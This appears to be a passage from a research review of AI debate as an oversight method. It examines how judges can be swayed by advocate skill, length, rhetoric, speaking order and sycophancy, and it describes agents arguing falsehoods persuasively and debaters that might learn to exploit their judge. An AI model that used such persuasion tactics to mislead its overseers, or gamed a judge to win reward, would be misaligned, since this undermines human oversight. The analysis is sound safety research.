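The protocol's rules may have limited what the speeches could add. Neither side could change its position, so a critic that spotted a bug late, as in the tree case, had to argue against its own discovery. The result also applies only to judging finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead trains models on the judge's verdicts. There, an extra rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but gave a standard judge no advantage in preliminary tests.

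### How far the results reach

Five pairings is a small sample, and the three that benefited from debate contain the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that debate starts to work once the judge passes some threshold of ability. If so, that ability is not the ability to solve the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and had no measurable gain.

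Every task also had a definite right answer, but even then the standard used to mark answers could be wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the same researchers found that judges accepted 90% of failing solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. They traced much of this to faults in the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the hidden test was written for nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge reasonably accepted that, but the benchmark counted the verdict as a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

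In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through flawed steps. A critic could then refute a step without refuting the answer, and the judge was scored only on the answer. A checkable objection is useful when the answer depends on the claim it attacks. This is usually true of a failing input to a program, but much less clear for a weak assumption in a research proposal, the sort of work Elasky and colleagues ultimately want judges to assess. They also did not train a model on the improved verdicts, so it is unknown whether a proposer would learn to give better answers or only answers whose flaws the critic misses.

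No independent replication of their results seems to have appeared by October 2026. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues does not test them directly because it used assigned positions and disputed facts. A closer test would still let the critic agree, use new pairings in which the critic is much better than a judge that rarely checks, and include a condition where the judge sees only the critic's vote.

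## Can skill, length or style win a verdict without better evidence?

If two advocates work from the same facts and one wins more often, access to evidence can't be the reason. The winner may be better at finding the point that matters, or may just sound better. Courts have this problem whenever one party can afford the better lawyer, and some of the most detailed measurements of AI judges come from law.

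### Swapping the advocates

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, uses 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each, which Suttle and Lillis take as a sign that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Each trial used a randomly chosen case and one argument for each side, written by different models. Twenty language-model judges ruled on every trial, some of them the same model set to different amounts of reasoning.

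Because chance decides which advocate gets which side, the merits of the cases cancel out. A judge that ignored the arguments would give each advocate about half the wins, so Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from one half. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

An advocate that wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a value of 0.25. The highest possible value is 0.5.

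Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These win rates understate how much a side gains by having the stronger advocate. Suppose a side wins with probability *a* when it has the stronger advocate and *b* when its opponent does. If advocates are assigned to sides at random, the stronger advocate wins (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 of the time, so *a* − *b* is twice the win rate's distance from 50%. If the stronger advocate wins 58% of the time, swapping advocates changes a side's chance of winning by 16 percentage points. At 71% the change is 42 points, and at 90% it is 80.

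The lowest averages may be inflated, because the measure uses absolute values and chance can only raise it. With roughly 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would appear to favour the stronger advocate about 54% of the time. Suttle and Lillis still found a statistically significant effect for all 20 judges, so chance does not fully explain any judge's result.

The researchers did not score whether the verdicts were right, and could not have, because they deliberately chose cases with no agreed answer. The win rates therefore can't show whether a judge that sided with GPT-5.1 recognised a sound reading of a statute that GPT-4o missed or was swayed by polished writing.

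### Judges that seem hard to persuade

A judge can score low on this measure because it forms its own view of a case and sticks to it, or because it can't tell a good argument from a poor one and its verdicts depend on chance or some irrelevant habit. The second kind of judge is useless, but win rates alone don't distinguish it from the first.

To separate them, Suttle and Lillis added a one-sided test. Each judge first decided cases from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received the same material in a fresh prompt, along with a GPT-5.1 argument for the opposite result and no rebuttal. The table compares some of these results with two-sided results from trials in which the advocates received only the facts and the legal question.

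| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pairing | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 82% | 93% |

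In the two-sided trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Magistral appear equally resistant to persuasion. When they read only one side, Magistral changed its verdict almost every time and Claude rarely did. GPT-5-nano had the lowest average of any judge in the two-sided trials, yet it changed 82% of its verdicts after a one-sided argument. Some of those changes are due to instability, since with no arguments it gave its more common answer only 72% of the time. It also significantly preferred one party in only 8 of the 15 cases, which does not suggest firm opinions. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the large commercial models resist advocates because they rely on their own analysis, while the smallest models often can't rank the arguments.

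A judge has to be fairly capable before a better argument can win it over in a two-sided debate, whereas in one-sided persuasion it only has to accept what it reads. This difference may explain why larger models were harder to persuade in earlier one-sided experiments, and why the two-sided results show no such simple pattern.

One-sided tests can also mislead. In another version, the judge saw its earlier verdict in the conversation before the opposing argument. GPT-5.1 then changed its verdicts less often, only 11% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. A debate gives the judge two opposing positions, so it has no single view to agree with.

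### What the stronger advocate did better

In half of the trials, the advocates had also read a summary of the arguments that lawyers made in the real case. If GPT-5.1 had been winning because it thought of better points, this summary should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. Persuadability fell slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of these drops was significant.

Suttle and Lillis then had a model argue against itself, giving the summary to only one side. Across all eight pairings of two advocates and four judges, the side with the summary won more often, with win rates from 51 to 68%. Only the result with GPT-4o as advocate and DeepSeek-chat as judge was significant on its own. They calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about once in 250 attempts. This probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the pairings as independent when they share two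 advocates and the same 15 cases.

GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, as one would expect if GPT-4o had been missing good points. So content matters to some extent. Suttle and Lillis say they can't quantify how much of GPT-5.1's lead comes from content and how much from presentation.

They also compared countries. Models probably know American law better than Irish law, and a judge that knows the law should be better at recognising a good legal argument. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the differences between countries were significant in only 13. With five cases per country, these differences may come from the cases themselves.

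Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair defending the same side of a case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. That could mean the AI judges respond to something that lawyers don't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than if they had guessed, so their picks are a poor standard for checking the AI judges.

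The number of arguments had a small effect that differed between judges. All four versions of Qwen and one version of GPT-5-nano significantly favoured the side that made more arguments, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, significantly favoured the side that made fewer. At the extremes, the side with more arguments won 59% of trials before one Qwen judge and 43% before one version of Gemini. Among the advocates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments, about 4.3 per submission, but GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive with about 3.8.

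Arguments are hard to count consistently. Two research assistants agreed on the count for only one submission in 50, because one split arguments more finely than the other. Suttle and Lillis used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label all 1,200 submissions, and its counts correlated at 0.55 with the counts they chose as the standard.

They also sorted arguments by whether they relied on the wording of the law, its purpose, its place in the wider legal system or precedent. Mixing types helped a little with 15 judges, but the effect was significant with only three. Submissions built mainly on wording did best, and those built mainly on purpose did worst. But a weak case may be what leads an advocate to argue from purpose, since lawyers quote the statute when it supports their client and talk about the legislature's aims when it doesn't. It would therefore be rash to advise advocates to avoid purpose based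 on this result. Still, GPT-5.1 relied on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55 to 66% for the other advocates, so its choice of arguments may explain part of its success.

### Raising the skill of both sides

An advocate's skill affects the verdict in these trials because the opponent is weaker. The usual plan for AI debate is to have two copies of the same model argue, so improving the model helps both sides.

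Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of debaters and judges separately. They paired 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT, as debaters and judges. The debates lasted three rounds, and the judge could not see any source article. The questions came from four datasets, 20 question-answer pairs from each.

The results are in Elo ratings, which Khan and colleagues also used to rank their debaters. Every model has one rating as a debater and another as a judge. The judge wins by choosing the right answer, and the debaters win if it chooses the wrong one. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' rating is *D*, the predicted probability of a correct verdict is

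*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

A judge should be right 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 64% when the judge's rating is 100 points higher, and 91% when it is 400 points higher. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predictions. Engels and colleagues choose the ratings that best fit the observed verdicts.

Elo differences convert directly to log-odds, with 100 points equal to about 0.58, so the legal results can go on the same scale. GPT-5.1 rated nearly 400 points higher than GPT-4o as an advocate when DeepSeek-chat was the judge, but the largest gap between any two advocates was about 90 points when GPT-5-nano was the judge.

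Engels and colleagues plotted these debate ratings against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. They used the Arena rating as a rough measure of general ability. On questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. The pattern was the same on two of the other three datasets. On the fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference in either role.

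They call the flat line for debaters an expected result of the adversarial set-up, and promising for oversight. But skill could still sway a judge, because a stronger debater on the wrong side also faces a stronger debater on the right side, and the two improvements may offset each other. Khan and colleagues had even found that judges became more accurate as both debaters grew more persuasive. Neither result is much evidence about debates in which one side is better than the other, as in the legal trials.

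Engels and colleagues also extend their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would work if the most capable system were 400 points above the first trusted judge in general ability. They allow for a chain of intermediate models, each of which has to judge the next correctly. Debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, while three other oversight games, which involve tasks such as finding hidden code or spotting a liar, succeed 9 to 14% of the time. Debate looks far better mainly because a judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, so its success rate is barely better than guessing.

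The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's strongest debaters are far more capable than any that Engels and colleagues tested. The trend is flat up to GPT-4o but may change with stronger models.

### Messages of 30 to 300 words

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer messages even when the added content does not justify it. It is an obvious concern in debate because a model can easily write more. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, varied message length to see when a judge would choose a falsehood.

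Agarwal and Khanna also used TruthfulQA. One agent explains the correct answer in neutral terms. Another defends a false answer as forcefully and emotionally as it can, and is instructed to show no doubt. Each writes one message with no rebuttal, and a judge then picks an answer and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model plays all three roles. They set ten different length limits, from 30 to 300 words, and always gave both agents the same one.

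Their basic measure, the persuasion override rate, is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted version divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all verdicts:

(sum of *c* over wrong verdicts) / (sum of *c* over all verdicts).

The confidence *c* is the product of two numbers. The first is the judge's self-rating divided by 5. The second is the larger of the probabilities the model assigns to the words "Answer A" and "Answer B", after rescaling them to add up to 1. A judge that rates itself 4 out of 5 and gives its answer a rescaled probability of 0.92 has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

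Suppose a judge gets one verdict in four wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 in the mistake and 0.6 in each correct verdict. The plain error rate is 25%, and the weighted rate is 0.9/2.7, or 33%. If the judge's confidence in the mistake were only 0.3, the weighted rate would fall to 14%. The weighted rate therefore depends on how confident the judge is in its errors relative to its correct verdicts. It cannot reveal that a judge is too sure of everything, because multiplying every confidence by the same number leaves the rate unchanged.

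For most of the five models, the weighted rate was lowest when messages had a limit of 90 to 120 words. After that they diverged:

| Judge | Weighted rate as the limit rises past 120 words |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rises again by 300 words |
| Granite 3.2 8B | Rises again by 300 words |
| Mistral 7B | Rises |
| Phi-4 14B | Stays fairly low and steady |

Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short messages leave out details the judge needs, while long ones give the persuasive agent more room for emotional appeals. Llama and Qwen 14B, the fifth model, still gave wrong verdicts as messages grew longer, but were less sure of them. Phi-4 often stayed confident when it was wrong.

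All five judges are small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a large current model might not show the same pattern. The design is a bigger problem. Both sides always had the same length limit, so the experiment does not show whether judges favor the longer of two messages (verbosity bias). It does not isolate style either, because the false answer was always the emotional one and the true answer always the neutral one. The judge also never answered without reading the messages. Because TruthfulQA collects questions that models tend to get wrong, some of the overrides may be mistakes the judge would have made anyway.

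A direct test of length would give extra words, but no extra reasons or facts, to the true side in some debates and the false side in others. The legal trials do not provide such a test, because they capped every submission at 300 words and counted arguments rather than words.

### Rhetoric in detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used people instead of models as judges and changed one side's rhetoric at a time. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions, which the judges had not read. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides recounted the facts, then argued their case, then rebutted the other side.

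Each story has one plain debate and 16 altered ones. In the altered versions, either the side accusing the culprit or the side accusing the innocent suspect uses one of four techniques in its argument and rebuttal:

- Anchoring makes one fact from the opening the reference point and keeps returning to it, even while answering the other side's evidence.
- Fallacies come in seven kinds, such as misstating the opponent's case or claiming that there are only two possible explanations.
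- Jargon turns ordinary facts into legal or forensic language, so that a mix-up about timing becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- Added length gives the side a second reason for its accusation, with supporting facts and an explanation.

The analysis included 369 people, of whom 297 judged an altered debate and 72 an unaltered one. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the right side. Pooling the results for the four techniques, Liu and colleagues found that using one shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, a side would win about 59% of the time if it used one of these techniques and 41% if its opponent did.

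| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Added length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the data do not show that any technique works better than the others. The experiment had about 75 people per technique, too few to compare the techniques reliably. The pooled result, however, is reasonably solid evidence that something in these rewrites influenced people.

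It is less clear that style changed the verdicts. Adding length produced the largest estimate, but it also gives the judge another reason backed by facts, and moving towards the side that offers more reasons isn't necessarily a bias. Liu and colleagues report no pooled figure that excludes this technique, though the other three estimates are smaller and in the same direction.

The opponent in these debates also never reacts to the manipulation, even when the other debater misstates its case. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's turns and left the other side's text as it was in the plain debate. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent will point out this kind of trick, so a live opponent might have reduced the effect. The study also had no consultancy condition, in which a single advocate argues unopposed. The title's claim that debate is "compromised" would be more convincing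 with evidence that the same rhetoric does no more harm in consultancy than in debate.

The 8.6-point shift can be compared with the persuadability measure from the legal trials because both equal half the change in a side's chances when the advantage moves from its opponent to itself. The shift is close to the lowest average among the AI judges in those trials, about 8 points. The tasks are too different to conclude that people are harder to sway, but the comparison suggests that the effect on people was not unusually large.

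### Why the detective debates say little about AI judges

Liu and colleagues also ran six AI judges on every debate, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. These judges' verdicts can't reliably show how often the alterations work, because Liu and colleagues used the same judges to select the altered versions. They kept a version only if at least one of the six moved towards the manipulated side, compared with the plain debate, and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version and tested it the same way.

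All 64 altered debates moved at least one AI judge because any that didn't had been thrown out. Even harmless rewrites could pass this filter by chance. Suppose the six judges split three to three on the plain debate, as they did for two of the stories, and each has a 10% chance of changing its verdict on any rereading, whatever the text. The chance that at least one of the three judges opposed to the manipulated side moves towards it is 1 − 0.9³, about 27%. The chance that none of the other three moves away is 0.9³, about 73%. Roughly one harmless rewrite in five would therefore pass, and repeated attempts would eventually produce enough to fill the collection.

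The versions that passed also varied a lot in their effect. In one story, five of the six judges originally chose the culprit. Adding jargon to the other side changed all five of those verdicts in one version but only one in another. A fair estimate for AI judges would require new rewrites that no judge had screened, and several runs per judge to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

The human result is not circular in this way, because no human verdicts were used to select the rewrites. But the rewrites were chosen because they looked promising, so an average attempt at jargon or anchoring might have less effect. The selected versions are still relevant as a warning, because a debater trained to win would also keep what worked on its judge.

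Most people did not notice the manipulation. When asked afterwards, 30% correctly named the side that had used it and 11% named the technique. Those who identified the manipulative side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they answered these questions after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased. People who mentioned physical evidence in their written explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but the cause is uncertain here too. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether prompting judges to look for such evidence would help.

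### How much should a judge move?

A judge that no argument can move gains nothing from debate. Suttle and Lillis connect this to the legal right to be heard, which is worth little before a judge who has already decided. They also say that a judge who always follows the most convincing advocate isn't doing the job. They don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be, and they regard the question as ultimately political because it depends on how a justice system ought to treat people who argue badly.

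Changes in a judge's verdict are easier to evaluate in oversight, at least where questions have right answers, because they are good if they make the judge more accurate. For example, three hypothetical judges might each be right 70% of the time without a debate. They then hear debates between two advocates of unequal skill, and the stronger advocate defends the truth in half of them.

| Judge | Right when the stronger advocate defends the truth | Right when it defends the falsehood | Overall accuracy | Stronger advocate wins |
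| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the arguments | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Follows the better speaker | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the evidence | 85% | 79% | 82% | 53% |

The last judge benefits most from debate, yet it scores only 0.03 on the persuadability measure, close to the judge that ignores everything. It learned things it needed to know from both advocates, and it mattered little which advocate said them. So a low score can come from a stubborn judge, a confused one or a very good one. Swapping the advocates on questions with known answers would distinguish these judges and show how much accuracy a judge loses when the better advocate argues for the wrong side.

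Some of a debater's skill lies in finding evidence, such as the clause that decides a case or the right passage from a long story. A judge that was insensitive to this kind of skill would be ignoring evidence, so it isn't always right to filter out the effect of skill.

Developers can have the same model argue both sides. This removes most of the advantage that GPT-5.1 had over GPT-4o, but the debate may still be uneven because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a model may argue some positions better than others, whether or not they are true. For instance, the training data may contain a lot of confident writing that repeats a common misconception, while the corrections may be short and full of qualifications. Two copies of the same model could then argue that question unequally well, even though their overall ratings are identical.

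## Do speaking order and the number of rounds change the verdict?

The order of two equally good arguments may favour one of them. Researchers use "order" for three different things. Presentation order is the order in which the finished arguments appear in the text the judge reads, and an experimenter can reverse it without changing either argument. Speaking order is the order in which the speakers write when each can read and answer what came before, so reversing it produces different arguments. Label order is which answer is called A and which B.

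Many experiments confound speaking order with answer label and position in the transcript. If the debater for answer A always opens, a judge's preference for A could come from A having the first label, appearing first in the transcript or being argued first.

### Reading the same arguments in both orders

Suppose a judge reads 100 finished debates twice, once with the correct side first and once with it second. The table sorts the debates by whether the judge chose the correct side each time.

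| | Right when the correct side is second | Wrong when the correct side is second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when the correct side is first | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong when the correct side is first | 10 | 10 |

The judge is right in 80 debates when the correct side comes first and in 60 when it comes second. It picks the first side in both orders in 30 debates, and the second side in both orders in 10. Random inconsistency alone would make these last two numbers about equal, so the difference between them shows position bias.

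Averaging the two orders gives an accuracy of 70%. Each side speaks first once, so neither gains from its position, and comparisons between debaters are fair. But averaging doesn't improve the individual verdicts. In 40 debates the judge's answer changed with the order, and someone without the answer key can't tell which answer was right. In another 10 the judge was wrong both times, so a verdict that stays the same when the order is swapped can still be false. A judge that ignored the arguments and always chose the side that spoke first would average 50%, the same as guessing at random.

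Kenton and colleagues found that judges often preferred one answer position, and more so after a debate than under other protocols. Judging each question in both orders instead of one random order made no significant difference to average accuracy and slightly reduced its variance. This is expected, because random placement puts the correct side first about half the time, so the bias balances out over many questions. They concluded that randomising is enough, and it requires half as many judgements. That is reasonable for estimating average accuracy. But if someone acts on a single verdict, or uses it as a reward in training, the bias can still help one side, and randomising only means that chance determines which side.

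They also generated new debates for the reversed order, so their swap did not test presentation alone. Khan and colleagues had kept the same debates and changed only the order in which the judge read them. When Khan and colleagues ran only one order, however, they always put the correct answer first, as they told Kenton and colleagues privately. In the example above, this would have produced an accuracy of 80% instead of 70%.

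### The second speaker's extra reply

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the second speaker also sees what the first has just written. Over three sequential rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's messages, but the first speaker can't answer the second speaker's last message.

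Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. This experiment came before their debates about little-known technologies and used questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on a creation that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

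The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 such questions. They kept the 145 on which every model gave the same view when they reworded the question, and treated these views as the models' prior beliefs. Every pair of models then debated every question, with three turns each of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

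Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and each model spoke first in half of them. Without any bias from speaking order, the second speaker should win about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than would be plausible by chance. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

Carro and colleagues conclude that sequential debate favours the second speaker, who has an extra chance to attack and the last word. But their design allows another explanation. Before each sequential debate, the opener chose a side after reading a description of the judge, whose supposed views the researchers had written to conflict with the opener's own. Openers often switched sides to suit this description, which left the second speaker defending the view the opener had originally held. The actual judge, Haiku, never played the character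 described and was told to be objective. If Haiku shared the opener's original view, the second speaker had the easier side.

Letting each model open once does not remove this problem. If both models would choose the same side, the opener defends it in both debates and the second speaker opposes it in both. The simultaneous debates give some idea of how much the side matters. In those debates, each model argued both sides and Haiku read the arguments in both orders, but on an average question about 85% of Haiku's verdicts still went to the same side. A cleaner test of speaking order would assign the sides and have each side speak first in half of the debates.

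Kenton and colleagues had compared simultaneous and sequential turns a year earlier and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. They took this to mean that the second speaker's extra reply is unimportant. But accuracy is a poor way to detect an advantage from speaking second, because the advantage goes to the correct side about as often as to the wrong one. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time with no order effect, and speaking second adds 0.5 to a side's log-odds. The judge will then be right 79% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 59% when it speaks first. The average is 69%, so an order effect of 20 points lowers overall accuracy by only one point.

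The two results may therefore both be correct. Testing this would require counting wins by speaking position, as Carro and colleagues did, on questions with known answers, as Kenton and colleagues did. Speaking order may also affect people and AI judges differently, since the human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates tended to favour the side that spoke first.

### Arguing against one's own belief

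The debate format also affected which models looked persuasive. With simultaneous turns, GPT-4o had an Elo rating of −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88. With sequential turns, they were nearly equal, at −60 and −54. The ratings of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed, and o3 was far ahead in both formats.

All four models had higher ratings when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the central assumption of AI debate, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. They count a debater as lying only if it believes the position it defends is false, so a debater can argue for a wrong answer without lying.

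The judge's own opinion could produce the same pattern. These models were probably trained to hold similar views on many moral questions, so a debater arguing for its own view may also be arguing for Haiku's. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced the verdicts.

They also asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its belief. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. In simultaneous debates, models attacked their opponents more when arguing against their own beliefs. The researchers suggest that defending a position one does not hold may require a more elaborate argument, as lying does in people.

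Oddly, the arguments with better ratings lost more often. One possible explanation is that Haiku mostly voted for the position instead of the argument. But the two models may also have valued different things, since GPT-5-chat compared individual messages while Haiku judged whole debates. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show whether either preference makes a judge less accurate.

### A stronger agent speaking first or last

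In peer deliberation, speaking order can matter even more, because each speaker also votes and may change its answer. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, September 2026) studied groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three speak in turn for four rounds, and each can read everything written so far. A majority vote on their last answers decides the outcome.

The researchers formed ten such groups from seven models and gave each group 798 multiple-choice questions, mainly in science and mathematics. In one condition the strong agent spoke first in every round, and in the other it spoke last. They measured the strong agent's influence as the percentage of questions on which the group adopted its answer, counting only questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when working alone and the group then adopted one of their two answers.

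| Condition | Group accuracy | Strong agent's influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong agent speaks first | 68.8% | 79.8% |
| Strong agent speaks last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Last, told to be less agreeable | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Last, told to be more agreeable | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Last, told to be less agreeable, with more agreeable weak agents | 67.2% | 71.4% |

Moving the strong agent from speaking last to speaking first raised its influence by 21 points but accuracy by only 2.3. When answering alone, the strong models were right 62.3% of the time and the weak ones 41.3%. The effect on influence shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra percentage point by which the strong model's solo accuracy exceeded the weak one's.

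Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the speaking order the same. They give the strong agent a prompt describing a personality low in agreeableness, a trait associated with cooperation and going along with others. This recovered a little under half of the lost influence and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong agent more influence but made the group less accurate, probably because the weak agents sometimes had something useful to contribute. Prompts for high or low extraversion affected message length more reliably than which agent prevailed.

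The remedy has limited practical value in this form. It requires knowing which agent is stronger, and a developer who knows that can let the stronger agent speak first, which did slightly better and needs no personality prompt. The remedy may help when the stronger agent can't speak first, for example when a reviewing model has to wait for drafts from cheaper models.

Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias, but they tested only the first and last positions. An agent that speaks last also follows two messages from copies of the same model, which often agree, so it may lose influence because it is outnumbered before it speaks. Putting the strong agent between the two weak ones would help distinguish a first-speaker bias from the effect of being outnumbered, as would testing groups of three equally able models that start with different answers.

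### Why the last viewpoint can win

Another experiment on peer deliberation seems to show the opposite. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers and reasoning and answered again. The researchers changed only the order of these finished answers, and the group did best when the correct ones came last.

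On a set of logic puzzles, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 41.2% to 64.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 70.4% to 81.8%. GPT-4o-mini improved from 87.2% to 90.4%, and the larger Qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%. The stronger models had less room to improve, so their smaller gains don't prove that those models are less sensitive to order.

Putting the correct answers last requires an answer key, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without one, in which the answer that most agents agree on goes last. The gains were much smaller, at 1.6 points on the logic puzzles for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. This method gives the majority extra weight even when it is wrong.

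They also tested whether late answers win because they are late or because they are correct. For three questions, they collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-7B, placed one group first and gradually added the other after it. The results moved towards the later group even when it was wrong. In the most favourable conditions, about 20 late answers were enough to overturn 40 earlier ones. That ratio is not very reliable because it comes from only three questions, but the direction of the effect matches the main experiment.

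Xu and colleagues point out that in Zhang's experiment the order affects only how an agent reads answers that already exist, while in the newer experiment an agent that speaks early can change what the others write. A preference for the latest message can even give the first speaker an advantage.

A strong agent can do better by speaking first even when every agent tends to copy the most recent message. Suppose that a strong agent favours answer X, two weak agents favour Y, and each agent copies the last message it has read 60% of the time and otherwise gives its own answer. If the strong agent speaks first, the next agent copies X 60% of the time, which gives X a majority. If the strong agent speaks last, both weak agents have already chosen Y and X cannot win.

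The example covers only one round. In a second round, the first weak agent would read the strong agent's message just before answering, so speaking last should be less of a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues still found a large difference after four rounds, which suggests that agents also tend to stick to their earlier answers or follow an early majority.

The difference in method can explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that it does. The experiments also used different models, questions, group sizes and numbers of rounds. A direct test would show a new agent the messages from the sequential groups' finished transcripts in different orders. If this agent favoured whichever message came last, while the first speaker still won in the original groups, both effects would be real.

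A judge who reads a finished debate is more like the agents in Zhang's experiment, because the judge's thoughts can't change the arguments. In a sequential debate, the second speaker may benefit both from having an extra reply and from having their message read last. Reversing the order of the messages can't separate these two advantages, because each reply would then come before the argument it answers.

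### Political debates in which the order effect faded

Order effects do not always last until the end of a discussion. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3.2 discuss American politics as a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated affiliation. Each gave an opening statement, took part in ten rounds and gave a closing statement. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated every message from 1 to 7 for agreement with a statement about the topic.

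The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order significantly affected the average ratings in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents tended to lean right when the Republican spoke first and left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

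Ten rounds of discussion may have removed the bias, or the agents may simply have drifted back to whatever Llama 3.2 tends to say about these topics. Bandaru and colleagues found that announcing the closing statement shifted attitudes more than an ordinary last round did. On most topics, the announcement moved the Republican agents towards the Democrats' position, and the researchers suspect that the model's training caused this.

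These debates also had no judge or vote. The ratings measure what the agents wrote, and an agent can soften its language without changing the answer it would choose. Still, an order effect in the first rounds may be a poor predictor of the final result, so experiments should measure both the early effect and the final result.

### Three rounds or one

Later rounds might justify the trouble that speaking order causes if they helped the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether they do on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a text, which was a story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a graduate-level science question. The judge could see everything in the other six, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, the same science questions without the explanation, and college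 questions with images.

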